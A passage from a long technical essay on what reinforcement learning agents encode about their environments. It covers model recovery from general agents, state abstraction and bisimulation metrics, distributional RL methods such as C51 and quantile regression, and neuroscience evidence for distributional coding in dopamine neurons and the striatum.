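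We can recover probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose leaving a room at the fork takes the agent back to S, which also has a red button and a blue button that do nothing. We give the agent this goal: "Press red or blue, then go through the left-hand door ten times. If you pressed red, arrive in A at most k times. If you pressed blue, arrive in A more than k times." The agent should press the button for the more likely outcome, so we can learn which outcome that is from its first move.

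In the gamble, the chance of arriving in A at most 4 times in 10 trips is 38%, and the chance of at most 5 is 62%. So an optimal agent presses blue when k is 4 or less and red when k is 5 or more. In the original fork, it presses blue for every k below 10. Dividing the k at which the agent switches by the number of trips gives an estimate of the probability of arriving in A, which is 0.5 for the gamble and 1 for the fork.

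Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate P̂ is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the gamble, the probability estimated from an optimal agent with 51-stage goals is off by at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal one needs 101-stage goals for the same guarantee. Rare outcomes are harder to recover because the error can be large relative to their probability. If left led to A only 1% of the time, the error bound for the optimal agent with 51-stage goals would be 0.02, twice the probability itself.

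An experiment tested agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it shrank as the goals got deeper, at about the rate in the formula. A low average failure rate seems to be enough to recover the environment, at least when the environment is this small.

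The number of stages matters because choices about the next step reveal almost nothing. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve in one step. In the gamble, such an agent goes left if asked to be in A or the empty room next, and right if asked to be in B next. These choices are optimal whether left leads to A 1% or 99% of the time. The agent's action values, if it has any, would reveal more. For the goal "reach A", the value of going left is 0.9 times the probability that left leads to A, so an observer could calculate the probability from that value.

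Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. Here δ must be less than 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons does at least half as well as the best possible agent, and we can learn nothing about the environment from its choices. The estimates are also less accurate for a given number of stages. In a separate proof for agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough, such as "either arrive in A three times running or miss it twice running".

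The theorem also holds when the agent can't see which state it is in. Such an agent can still pursue a goal about rooms because there is no time limit. After pressing a button, it can move at random until it has gone through the left-hand door ten times. It needs the probability only to choose the button. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. The theorem fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of to the hidden states, since an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could then be optimal without any information about the doors.

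### Why the possibility and impossibility results agree

An observer who has only a table of action values can't rule out any transition model, whereas the results above often leave just one. There is no contradiction, because the observers start with different information:

| What the observer has | Outcomes of actions | Can the observer recover the transitions? |
|---|---|---|
| Values for any number of goals, but no rewards | Certain or random | No |
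| Values and rewards for one goal | Certain | Yes, if no two states tie |
| Values and one reward function, for every policy and discount factor | Random | Not always |
| Values and rewards for at least as many goals as states | Random | Yes, for almost all rewards |
| Choices for goals one step ahead | Random | No |
| Choices for goals with many stages | Random | Approximately |

The observer in the theorem by Yau and colleagues has even less information, seeing only the value of the starting state. Value equivalence fits the same pattern, since extra value functions can rule out false models.

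Most agents fall between these cases. A program trained on one game has one reward function, and many of the game's screens may have nearly equal values. An observer can learn much more about the environment from a household robot that can follow thousands of instructions, provided the observer knows what counts as success for each one.

### Recoverable information and the model an agent uses

The evidence that an agent has learned something comes from the accuracy of the extracted model and from how it improves as the agent gets better. Finding exactly one model is not in itself evidence of learning. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with at least as many goals as states, almost any table of numbers has a single best-fitting model, even if the numbers are not the values of any real environment. An untrained agent's table would have one too.

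An agent may make decisions without using the model its policy encodes, even if that model is accurate. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table of driving times between every pair of towns may contain enough information to reconstruct much of the road network, but a driver can look up a time without drawing a map. An agent could likewise answer every either-or question from a huge list of memorised answers. An observer could work out the transition probabilities from that list, although no entry contains one.

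In the Reacher experiments with new goals, a separate planning program used the model extracted from the agent's values to work out how to reach the target joint velocity. The agent itself had no values for velocity goals and no procedure for working them out. Letcher and colleagues describe the results as hidden generalisation capabilities of the agent, but the results show only that its values contained enough information for another program to solve the task.

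*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) looks for a world model in an actor-critic agent trained on Crafter, a survival game. The researchers changed one detail of the game's state at a time and recorded how the critic's value changed. They conclude that the critic forms an implicit world model after enough training. Such edits can reveal facts about the environment. If the screen at the fork showed what was in each room, removing the reward from A would lower the value of S in the original fork but not in the twin, where left leads to C. The edit works like a second goal, but the result shows only that the value depends on what is in A. A critic can learn that dependence without predicting that A comes next.

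An agent whose experience has been uneven shows the difference most clearly. Take a goal-conditioned agent that has learned only the goals "reach X" and "reach Y" on the larger fork. After the swap of links, A leads to Y and B leads to X, but the agent has retrained only from A and B, so its values for going left at S are out of date:

| | Goal: reach X | Goal: reach Y |
|---|---|---|
| Going left at S | 0.81 | 0 |
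| State value of A after retraining | 0 | 0.9 |
| State value of B after retraining | 0.9 | 0 |

An observer who divides the first row by 0.9 gets 0.9 and 0, which matches B. The extracted model therefore has the left-hand door leading to B, although the agent has been through that door many times and has always arrived in A. The observer assumes that all the agent's values describe a single environment, but some describe it before the change and others after.

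Richens and colleagues consider how to recover the model that an agent itself relies on. If we assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible by its own model's standards, we can use the same questions to recover that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, so we can't use the method to find out whether it does.

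## What detail about the environment can a value-based agent discard?

If rooms A and C are both worth 10, an observer can't tell from an agent's values which of them is behind a door, and the agent may not need to know either. Even if the left-hand door led to A or C at random, an agent that treated them as a single room would make the same choices and collect as much reward as one that told them apart.

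State abstraction means treating several states as one. It reduces the experience an agent needs, because what the agent learns in one of the merged states applies to the others. But an agent that has merged A and C can't represent which of them it is in, or how often the door leads to each.

### Five rules for merging states

In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman list five rules for merging states, which they analysed in an earlier paper (2006). The table orders them from strictest to most permissive. If a rule allows two states to merge, so do all the rules below it.

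| Rule | What merged states must share | A place that can merge with S under this rule but no stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | Rewards, and the chance of moving to each group of merged states | A second fork with the same rooms behind its doors |
| Values for all policies | Action values under every policy that treats merged states alike | Going left gives 9 at once, going right gives 4.5 |
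| Q*-irrelevance | Action values under the best policy | A fork where the left-hand room has two exits, which give 10 and 0 |
| Best action and its value | The best action and what it returns | Going left gives 9 at once, going right gives 2 |
| Best action | The best action | Going left gives 100 at once, going right gives 1 |

An agent can merge rooms A and C under all five rules. Each room has a single action, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, so the two rooms have the same rewards, transitions, values and best action.

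At the place in the table's second row, which we can call D, going left gives 9, going right gives 4.5, and either move ends the run. S has the same action values, so Q*-irrelevance allows S and D to merge. Model-irrelevance keeps them apart because going left gives an immediate reward of 0 at S and 9 at D.

The difference matters if the reward for leaving A drops to 0 and the left-hand door always leads to A. Going left from S then returns 0, but going left from D still returns 9, and an agent with one entry for both places can't store both numbers. Model-irrelevance doesn't protect against every change either. If only C stopped giving a reward, an agent that had merged A and C couldn't store a separate value for each.

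According to Walsh and colleagues, planning with merged states still finds a best policy under every rule except the most permissive. That rule fails, for example, in a hallway with one door to S and another to the place where going left gives 100. Left is the best action in both places, so the rule merges them. Both doors then seem to lead to the same place, and the agent has no reason to choose the better one.

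Q-learning succeeds and fails in the same cases, but some of its estimates may never settle if merged states share only their best action and its value. The estimate for going right could drift between 4.5 and 2, depending on which of the two places the agent had visited more often. It would stay below 9, though, so the agent would still go left.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the rules with a grid world that also has a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter for a fixed penalty. Q*-irrelevance keeps the agent's position and the colour but drops the counter. The rule that preserves the best action and its value also drops the colour. The best-action rule keeps only one of the agent's two position coordinates, and planning with that coordinate alone gives a worse policy.

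### Bisimulation and its distances

Model-irrelevance is also known as bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group of bisimilar states. More than one grouping can satisfy this definition, and keeping every state separate always does. Researchers usually want the coarsest grouping, which merges as much as the definition allows.

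An exact rule is too strict for most purposes. If leaving C gave 10.01, for example, A and C would no longer be bisimilar. A bisimulation metric instead measures how far apart two states are:

d(x,y) = max [ |R(x,a) − R(y,a)| + γ W(P(· | x,a), P(· | y,a)) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance achievable by pairing the possible next states of x with those of y. The distances between next states come from d itself, so a program can start with every distance at 0 and apply the formula repeatedly until the distances converge.

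Rooms A and B are 5 apart because their rewards are 10 and 5. If we treat the end of a run as a state with no further reward, it is 10 away from A. When we compare going left at S with going left at D, the rewards differ by 9 and the next states are 10 apart, which gives 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. The same comparison for going right gives 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The distance between S and D is the larger of the two values, 18.

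| Pair of states | Largest difference in action values | Bisimulation distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 |
| S in the fork and S in the twin | 0 | 0 |
| S in the fork and S in the gamble | 0 | 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 9 |
| S and D | 0 | 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 |

The difference between two states' best values is never larger than their bisimulation distance, but it can be much smaller. Bisimulation therefore preserves some facts that action values lose. It distinguishes the fork from the gamble, but not from the twin.

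Those facts depend on the goal, because the formula includes the reward. If there is no reward anywhere, the reward term is always 0, so the distances, which start at 0, stay there. The coarsest bisimulation then merges the whole environment into a single state, however complicated its layout. If Blodgett's rats had stored only what this rule requires, they could not have learned their way around a maze with no reward.

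*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) concludes that bisimulation is better suited to a known, specific reward than to training for tasks that are still unknown. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) uses a similar rule based on what the agent can control instead of on reward. Walls limit an agent's movements whether or not the maze contains food, so this kind of representation need not collapse in an empty maze.

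### Teaching a network what to ignore

In a deep agent, images to which the encoder gives nearly the same code are in effect merged. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC, which trains the encoder so that distances between codes match bisimulation distances. For two recorded steps from x and y, training moves the distance between the codes toward

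|r_x − r_y| + γ W(predicted next code from x, predicted next code from y)

A learned model predicts a bell-shaped distribution for each of the next codes, given the actions the agent took. Using only those actions avoids finding a maximum over all actions.

In tests on simulated robots with plain backgrounds, an agent that learned to reconstruct its images generally did best. When natural videos played behind the robot, DBC did substantially better than the alternatives. In a realistic driving simulator, DBC travelled 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an ordinary actor-critic agent and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and its own next code. However, DBC's crashes were more violent than DeepMDP's.

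Zhang and colleagues also prove that the code remains useful for a new reward if everything that influences the new reward also influenced the old one. A code learned for walking worked when they trained the robot to stand or run. They would not expect it to work for picking up objects, because walking does not require representing those objects.

Exact bisimulation distances take a lot of computation. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) pairs next states at random instead of finding the best pairing, so the agent can learn the distances from pairs of recorded steps. Oddly, this means a state can have a nonzero distance from itself. If an agent always goes left in the gamble, two independent runs from S end up in different rooms half the time, and these rooms are 20 apart, so S is 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9 away from itself. The researchers correct for this when they compare codes. Adding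 the MICo distance to the training of five kinds of agent improved their overall scores on 60 Atari games.

Distances that depend on the agent's policy can also merge states that need different actions. Suppose an agent chooses left or right by coin toss, both at S and at a mirror-image fork where left leads to B and right leads to A. Neither place gives an immediate reward, and both lead to A or B with equal probability, so a distance like DBC's is 0 between them, even though their best actions are opposite. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example with immediate rewards. They propose comparing the rewards of individual actions before averaging, which makes the distance in their example positive.

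It is also unclear how much the distances contributed to the earlier successes. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods of this type across 370 combinations of task and noise. Two agents without any distance loss, DeepMDP and an ordinary actor-critic agent, were strong competitors. Greyscale videos, a common distraction in earlier studies, added little difficulty. Training encoders on the distance loss alone only slightly affected how well they filtered out noise. One of the best methods owed much of its success to keeping its codes at a standard length and learning to predict its own next code.

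### Predicting values, codes or observations

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, compare three kinds of code by what one can predict from them:

| Kind of code | What it must predict | Can S and D have the same code? |
|---|---|---|
| Value-only | The best action values | Yes |
| Self-predictive | The reward and the next code | No |
| Observation-predictive | The reward and the next observation | No |

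A value-only code satisfies Q*-irrelevance, and a self-predictive code satisfies model-irrelevance. Ni and colleagues show that every observation-predictive code is also self-predictive if the encoder can update its code from each new observation, and that every self-predictive code is enough to predict the optimal action values. Neither implication holds in reverse. A self-predictive code could merge rooms A and C, but if the rooms looked different, an observation-predictive code would have to predict which one the agent was about to see.

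Predicting the next code must be combined with some link to reward, because an encoder could predict perfectly by giving every image the same code, much as bisimulation merges everything when there is no reward. But the agent doesn't need a separate reward predictor if it also learns action values from the code. Ni and colleagues prove that the expected reward then follows from the same subtraction that recovers rewards from action values and known transitions. The subtraction gives a reward of 0 for going left at S and 9 for going left at D.

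The researchers compared the three kinds by training agents on simulated robots, with between 16 and 256 random numbers added to the observations. As they added more noise, observation-predictive agents got worse much faster than self-predictive ones, presumably because they were trying to predict the noise. The value-only agents did worst, which surprised the researchers because nothing required these agents to predict the noise. In 20 grid-world tasks with rare rewards and no added noise, observation-predictive agents did best and value-only agents again did worst.

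Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, train a code to predict rewards and to predict the next code as accurately as the agent's full history would allow. On six robot tasks with changing backgrounds, colours and camera angles, their agent averaged 701 points, compared with 599 for the best earlier method and 277 for DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct images. DBC scored 68, the lowest of any method tested. Training the same design to reconstruct images lowered its score from 701 to 417.

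In one of these tasks, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. The new agent gave similar codes to scenes that differed only by a rotation of the arm and target together. The same joint movements work in all these scenes, so the agent can ignore which way the arm points in the room. If the reward later depended on that direction, the agent might have to learn to represent it again. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their codes must be relearned when the reward changes.

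### An agent may keep what it could discard

All of these rules identify detail that an agent could ignore without doing worse, but they don't show that a trained agent has ignored it. An ordinary table of action values has separate entries for A and C, even though both are 10, and a network may also give the two rooms different codes.

Freed and colleagues note that a code preserving the agent's entire history would satisfy their training objective, so their theorems don't imply that training removes distractions. Instead, they limit the information the code can carry by adding a fixed amount of noise, and then check the result.

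They tested this on two robot-arm tasks, each with 88 possible backgrounds. For each image, they found the five images from other runs whose codes were most similar. In the cube-lifting task, 8% of the new agent's matches had the same background as the original image, compared with 41% for DreamerV3. An encoder that ignored the background completely would score about 1%, so the new agent seems to have kept some trace of it. The test could also miss information that has little effect on the distances between codes.

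*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* reports that training a bisimulation code with a model of what comes next can also preserve noise that never affects the reward, if that noise follows a predictable pattern over time. We therefore have to examine a trained network to find out what it kept, and researchers have often found that networks keep more than their training objective requires.

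### Can the division into states be part of valuing?

If an agent's goal helps determine which states it distinguishes, an observer may be able to infer something about the goal from those distinctions. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), Aronowitz makes the stronger claim that the way people divide up possibilities is part of what they value, not only evidence of it.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer cares about separating meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than, say, "spicy or not?". The question affects what she eats. Aronowitz considers Masha ambivalent, because some of her old values survive in the way she divides up her options. On a simple theory that identifies values with rewards, she would instead have secular values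 and an outdated way of describing her options.

These divisions might instead reflect only values. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. An engineer building a robot to trim a hedge maze would have it represent the height of the hedges, whereas a robot that only has to find the exit could use a floor plan. We could guess each robot's task from its states, but the reward came first, and the engineer chose the states to suit it.

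Aronowitz argues that the divisions people make don't depend on current rewards in this way. They also come from culture, past experience and general habits of perception. In one experiment, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages describe motion. Updating every division whenever our values change would also take a lot of mental effort. Since the divisions affect choices and contain information about values that current rewards don't explain, she concludes that they are part of valuing.

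The evidence supports the independence of these divisions better than it supports the conclusion. A French speaker who marks a turn as a new event doesn't obviously value turns. Masha is an invented case, and Aronowitz says she found no studies testing whether people's past values persist in how they divide up possibilities. One could also say that Masha has a habit that gets in the way of her values.

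Aronowitz replies that her view leaves more room for improving our values. She imagines a man, Zaid, who starts to divide up options as his bird-loving brother does, without yet caring about birds. On her view, dividing options this way gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds. If divisions are only descriptions, he should instead correct them to match his existing values.

An artificial agent can end up in Masha's position if its reward changes after its encoder has stopped learning. Suppose the encoder merged rooms A and C while both gave a reward of 10, and C then stops giving a reward. Even if the agent keeps updating its action values, it can learn only one value for the two rooms, somewhere between 0 and 10, because its states still leave out a difference that didn't matter under the old goal. Replacing the reward and retraining only the action values would therefore not fully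 remove the old goal's influence on what the agent does.

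## Do return distributions say more about the environment than averages do?

Averaging returns loses detail about chance, much as merging rooms A and C loses detail about places. In the gamble, going left returns 18 or 0 with equal probability, but a trained Q-learner stores the average, 9, a return it never receives. Distributional reinforcement learning trains the agent to predict how likely each return is, so it would store both returns and their probabilities.

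### Predicting every possible return

The return distribution Z(s,a) gives the probability of each possible return after action a in state s, under a given policy. Its average is the action value Q(s,a). Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning algorithm on the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Z(s′,a′)

The reward, the next state s′ and the next action a′ can all be random, and the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. To find an action's return distribution, we take the distribution for each possible next state and action, multiply every return by γ, add the reward, and mix the results according to their probabilities. In the gamble, leaving A returns 20 and leaving the empty room returns 0. Discounting turns these into 18 and 0, each with probability one half.

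| Environment | Q(S,left) | Return distribution for going left |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 9 | 9 for certain |
| Gamble | 9 | 18 or 0, equally likely |
| Twin | 9 | 9 for certain |

The return distribution distinguishes the gamble from the fork, but not the twin from the fork, because it doesn't represent rooms. Bellemare and colleagues stress that the distribution's probabilities describe randomness in the agent's interactions, not the agent's uncertainty about its environment. An agent that has tried the gamble's left-hand door once and received 18 might predict 18 with certainty. That prediction would be false, and it wouldn't show that it was based on a single try.

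When nothing is random, each return distribution is a single number, so a table of distributions holds no more information than a table of action values. The fork with swapped doors and odd rewards fits both tables. Even in the gamble, an observer who doesn't know the rewards can't tell what is random. The gamble's whole table of distributions also fits an environment where left always leads to A, but a coin toss decides whether the move itself brings a reward of 0 or −18.

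An observer who knows the rewards learns much more from the distribution. In the gamble, an action value of 9 was compatible with a door that leads to A a third of the time and to B two thirds. Such a door would return 18 or 4.5, never 0, so the distribution rules it out. The distribution also helps with the door to three inescapable rooms that give 0, 5 and 10 at every step. With γ at 0.9, a door that leads to all three equally often returns 0, 45 or 90, while a door that leads only to the first and last never returns 45.

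What the distribution adds, then, is information about chance, measured only in units of reward.

The distribution can also depend on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose a corridor leads to a junction where one door returns 9 for certain and another returns 18 or 0. The two doors have the same average, so the corridor is worth 8.1 whichever the agent chooses. But the corridor's return is 8.1 for certain if the agent chooses the safe door, and 16.2 or 0 if it chooses the risky one. Bellemare and colleagues show that if the agent keeps changing its preference, the averages still converge but the distributions may never settle.

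### Fixed returns or fixed probabilities

Bellemare and colleagues' algorithm, C51, uses 51 fixed returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. For each action, the network outputs a probability for each of these returns. After a step, the program takes the predicted distribution for the best next action, multiplies each fixed return by γ and adds the reward. The results usually fall between the fixed returns, so the program splits each probability between the two nearest. Training then moves the network's probabilities toward this target by reducing the cross-entropy between them, an error measure common in image classification.

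Suppose the fixed returns are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. At the original fork, the target for going left is 9, so the program puts a probability of 0.8 on 10 and 0.2 on 5. The average is still 9, but the distribution now makes a certain return look random. Something similar happened in Atari games. The games are deterministic, but C51 often predicted returns spread in nearly a bell curve. Bellemare and colleagues suspect that repeated discounting and rounding caused the spread.

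A predicted distribution can also be wide because the agent lacks information. In Pong, the exact moment of a reward depends on internal registers that the screen doesn't show, and C51's predictions had two peaks around that moment. So a wide prediction doesn't always reflect chance in the environment. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) proved in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that a version of this categorical method converges.

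*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. With four numbers per action, each number stands for a quarter of the probability. The numbers for going left would be 9, 9, 9 and 9 in the fork, and 0, 0, 18 and 18 in the gamble. Each number estimates the return at the middle of its share of the distribution, and their average approximates the action value (*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, 2019).

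In the simplest version, the highest of the four numbers rises by 7/8 of a step when a return is above it and falls by 1/8 of a step when a return is below it. These moves balance when seven in eight returns are below the number. With this quantile method, the designer doesn't have to choose a range of returns in advance. According to *QUOTA* (2018), it also performed better than the categorical method.

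### When the extra detail changes nothing

Like DQN, C51 chooses the action with the highest average return, so it rates a door that always returns 9 the same as one that returns 18 or 0 with equal probability. Yet its median score across 57 Atari games was 178% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN, and it beat DQN in 50 of the games. Bellemare and colleagues called it surprising that learning a distribution matters when the agent still maximises an average.

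In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) compared two learners given exactly the same experience, one learning average returns and the other learning distributions of returns. They proved that when both learners use tables and the usual learning rules, the average of the second learner's distribution equals the first learner's value after every update.

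The gamble shows why. Suppose both learners start at 0 and use a step size of 0.5. A run to the left returns 18. The first learner moves its value halfway, to 9, while the second puts half of its probability on 18 and leaves the rest on 0, for an average of 9. The next run returns 0. The first learner's value falls to 4.5. The second now has a probability of 1/4 on 18 and 3/4 on 0, so its average is also 4.5. The second learner's average still matches the first's value if it splits probabilities between fixed returns, provided those returns cover the whole range.

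Two agents with the same averages make the same choices. When values are stored in tables, this rules out two popular explanations of C51's success: that distributions make the estimated averages less noisy, and that they help the agent identify the best action.

The match also holds for some linear methods, in which each prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features. But it holds only if the learner adjusts cumulative probabilities, such as the chance that the return is at most 10, instead of the probability of each return separately. In a 12 × 12 grid world, the cumulative version performed identically to Q-learning when both used the same random seed. The version that adjusted each probability separately did better than Q-learning on some seeds and worse on others.

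Lyle and colleagues then compared linear agents on two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. The agent that learned averages learned faster, and having few features hurt the distributional agents more. When they replaced the fixed features with a small neural network that learned its own, C51 generally did better than DQN, though both eventually reached the same performance. A distributional agent without C51's softmax, the function that turns the network's outputs into probabilities, did worse than C51 on both tasks. Lyle and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the network's earlier layers and from the softmax.

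### Three explanations for the gain

The benefit may come from richer features that the earlier layers learn when the network predicts distributions. Bellemare and colleagues liken the probability of each return to an auxiliary prediction. A network that outputs only action values can represent S the same way in the fork and in the gamble, but one that outputs distributions must represent it differently in each.

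Researchers from DeepMind and Harvard found some direct evidence for richer features in 2020. They trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, froze them, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the screen from each network's last hidden layer. The reconstructions were substantially better for the distributional agent. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the extra detail caused the higher scores.

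Another possibility is that cross-entropy is easier to minimise than squared error. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) point out in *XQC* that the slope of the squared error with respect to the network's output grows with the error. If the estimate is 9 and the return is 18, the slope has size 9, and multiplying every reward by 100 makes it 900. With cross-entropy, the slope's size never exceeds √2, about 1.41.

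The researchers also measured how sharply the training error curves in different directions. If it curves much more in some directions than in others, a step small enough for the most curved direction makes little progress along the flattest. They trained 12 versions of a critic on a task in which a simulated dog had to trot, with five runs of each. Cross-entropy made the curvature much more even than squared error did, and versions with more even curvature tended to earn higher returns.

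The *XQC* analysis covers only one task, and its theoretical limit on the unevenness assumes a penalty on large weights that the agents didn't need in practice. *RN-D* (2026) provides a cleaner test of the loss, although it concerns policies instead of returns. Its agent divides the range of actions into bins and learns a probability for each bin. Switching to a loss resembling squared error, while keeping the same network and bins, removed most of the improvement. Only the policy's loss changed, so more detailed predictions of return can't explain that improvement.

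An earlier paper, *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019), developed an algorithm that minimises a different distance between distributions, and concluded that a better-behaved loss could not fully explain C51's performance. It also suggests that predicting a full distribution to compute an average could hurt performance. Lyle and colleagues' linear experiments are consistent with this.

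*Interpreting Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the gain to regularisation, a constraint or penalty that discourages some solutions. It argues that matching the shape of the distribution has an effect beyond that of matching the average. In actor-critic agents, this effect acts like a correction to the reward that changes how the agent explores where outcomes are random. The paper supports this with a mathematical analysis and experiments. If it is right, information about chance affects behaviour during training even when the agent chooses actions by their average returns.

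These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance may differ between agents. The evidence for easier optimisation is the most direct, because *RN-D* changed the loss and kept everything else the same. To the extent that easier optimisation explains a distributional agent's higher score, the score is little evidence that the agent has learned more about its environment.

### Distributions over visits

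A return distribution still merges chance with reward. If leaving the empty room in the gamble started to give a reward of 20, the agent would have to relearn the distribution for going left, which would now be a return of 18 for certain. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* by predicting a distribution over visits instead of returns.

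No run in the gamble looks like the ordinary successor row for going left, with its 0.45 for each room, because the agent visits one room and not the other. The distributional successor measure keeps the possible runs apart:

| Environment | Discounted visits after going left | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 1 to S, 0.9 to A | 1 |
| Gamble | 1 to S, 0.9 to A | 1/2 |
| Gamble | 1 to S, 0.9 to the empty room | 1/2 |
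| Twin | 1 to S, 0.9 to C | 1 |

Multiplying each pattern of visits by the rewards gives the return distribution. For the gamble, the original rewards give returns of 0.9 × 20 = 18 and 0.9 × 0 = 0. If the reward in the empty room is also 20, both patterns give 18. The ordinary row gives the correct new average of 18 but doesn't show that the return is now certain.

This works only if the reward in each state is fixed. Suppose left always leads to A, and leaving A pays 20 or 0 with equal probability. Every run has the same pattern of visits, so multiplying the visits by the average reward of 10 gives a return of 9 every time, although the actual return is 18 or 0.

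In principle, a complete successor table already contains this information, because the transitions under the agent's policy can be worked out from it, and Wiltzer and colleagues prove that those transitions determine the distributional measure. But someone with only the table would have to work out the transitions and then simulate many runs. The distributional measure gives the result directly, though it still depends on the policy.

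A large environment has too many possible patterns to list, so Wiltzer and colleagues train a fixed number of networks, each of which generates states from one kind of future. They tested the method in a grid world where wind blows the agent toward the corners. The networks learned distinct futures, whereas networks trained independently all predicted nearly the same mixture.

The method also predicted return distributions for new rewards more accurately than a learned transition model did, because the model's errors accumulated over long simulated runs. For one new reward in the windy grid, the method correctly found that one policy had the higher average return and another had the higher average over its worst 40% of returns. An ordinary successor representation can rank policies only by their average returns.

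### Dopamine neurons and the striatum

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain tend to fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. In the standard theory, they all signal the same error, similar to the term in brackets in the Q-learning update, and the brain learns an average. Researchers from DeepMind and Harvard proposed in 2020 that different neurons learn different predictions, because some respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones.

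Suppose one prediction rises three times as far after a good surprise as it falls after a bad surprise of the same size. In the gamble, it settles at 13.5, because three times its distance from 18 equals its distance from 0. A prediction with the opposite bias settles at 4.5, and an unbiased one at 9. At the original fork, all three settle at 9. The spread of the predictions therefore gives information about how random the outcome is.

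The team tested this idea on recordings from mice. The same 5-microlitre reward made some of one animal's 16 recorded dopamine neurons fire above their usual rate and others below it, as if the reward were better than some predictions and worse than others. Neurons that reacted more strongly to good surprises tended to need a larger reward before they fired above their usual rate. Other researchers have since offered different explanations of these data, and some doubt that the brain encodes distributions of value.

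In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for distributions in the striatum, the main target of these neurons. They trained thirsty mice to associate odours with amounts of water. Two odours meant no water, two meant 4 microlitres for certain, and two meant 2 or 6 microlitres with equal probability. The last two pairs had the same average, like the fork and the gamble. The mice licked about equally for both pairs before the water came, so licking could not explain a difference in brain activity.

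Lowet and colleagues recorded 13,997 neurons from 12 mice. Activity differed more between an odour that predicted a fixed reward and one that predicted a variable reward than between two odours with the same reward distribution. A decoder trained to distinguish one fixed-reward odour from one variable-reward odour also distinguished the other such pair at above-chance accuracy. As a group, the neurons therefore encoded variability partly independently of the particular smell, though they also carried information about the smell.

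In five mice, the researchers used a toxin to destroy many of the dopamine inputs on one side of the brain. Activity in the striatum on that side still distinguished rewarded from unrewarded odours, but it encoded variability less clearly. It also distinguished individual odours less well, mostly when one predicted a fixed reward and the other a variable one. This resembles what the richer-features explanation describes in artificial agents, but losing dopamine could have separately impaired the encoding of variability and of odour identity.

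The striatum has two main types of output neuron, D1 and D2, on which dopamine has opposite effects. Lowet and colleagues predicted that D1 neurons would mainly encode the better outcomes and D2 neurons the worse ones. Some odours were followed by 4 microlitres of water, and others, the uncertain odours, by either 2 or 6. Because 6 is further from zero than 4 is, and 2 is closer, the prediction implies that D1 activity for the uncertain odours should be further from the activity for "no water" than it is for the certain odours, and that D2 activity should be closer. Imaging of 945 D1 and 1,106 D2 neurons showed both effects. When the researchers switched each type on or off with light, the changes in licking also fitted their model better than the alternatives they tested.

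*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller, Butler and colleagues, 2024) reports distributional coding in primates, so the evidence extends beyond mice and the striatum.

A return of 9 could come from a reward of 10 one step later or about 11.1 two steps later. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that dopamine neurons together encode both the size and the timing of future rewards. Sousa (2024) calls the underlying learning method time-magnitude reinforcement learning, which learns how likely each combination of size and delay is. The 2025 paper's supplement lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice, a much smaller sample than in the striatum study.

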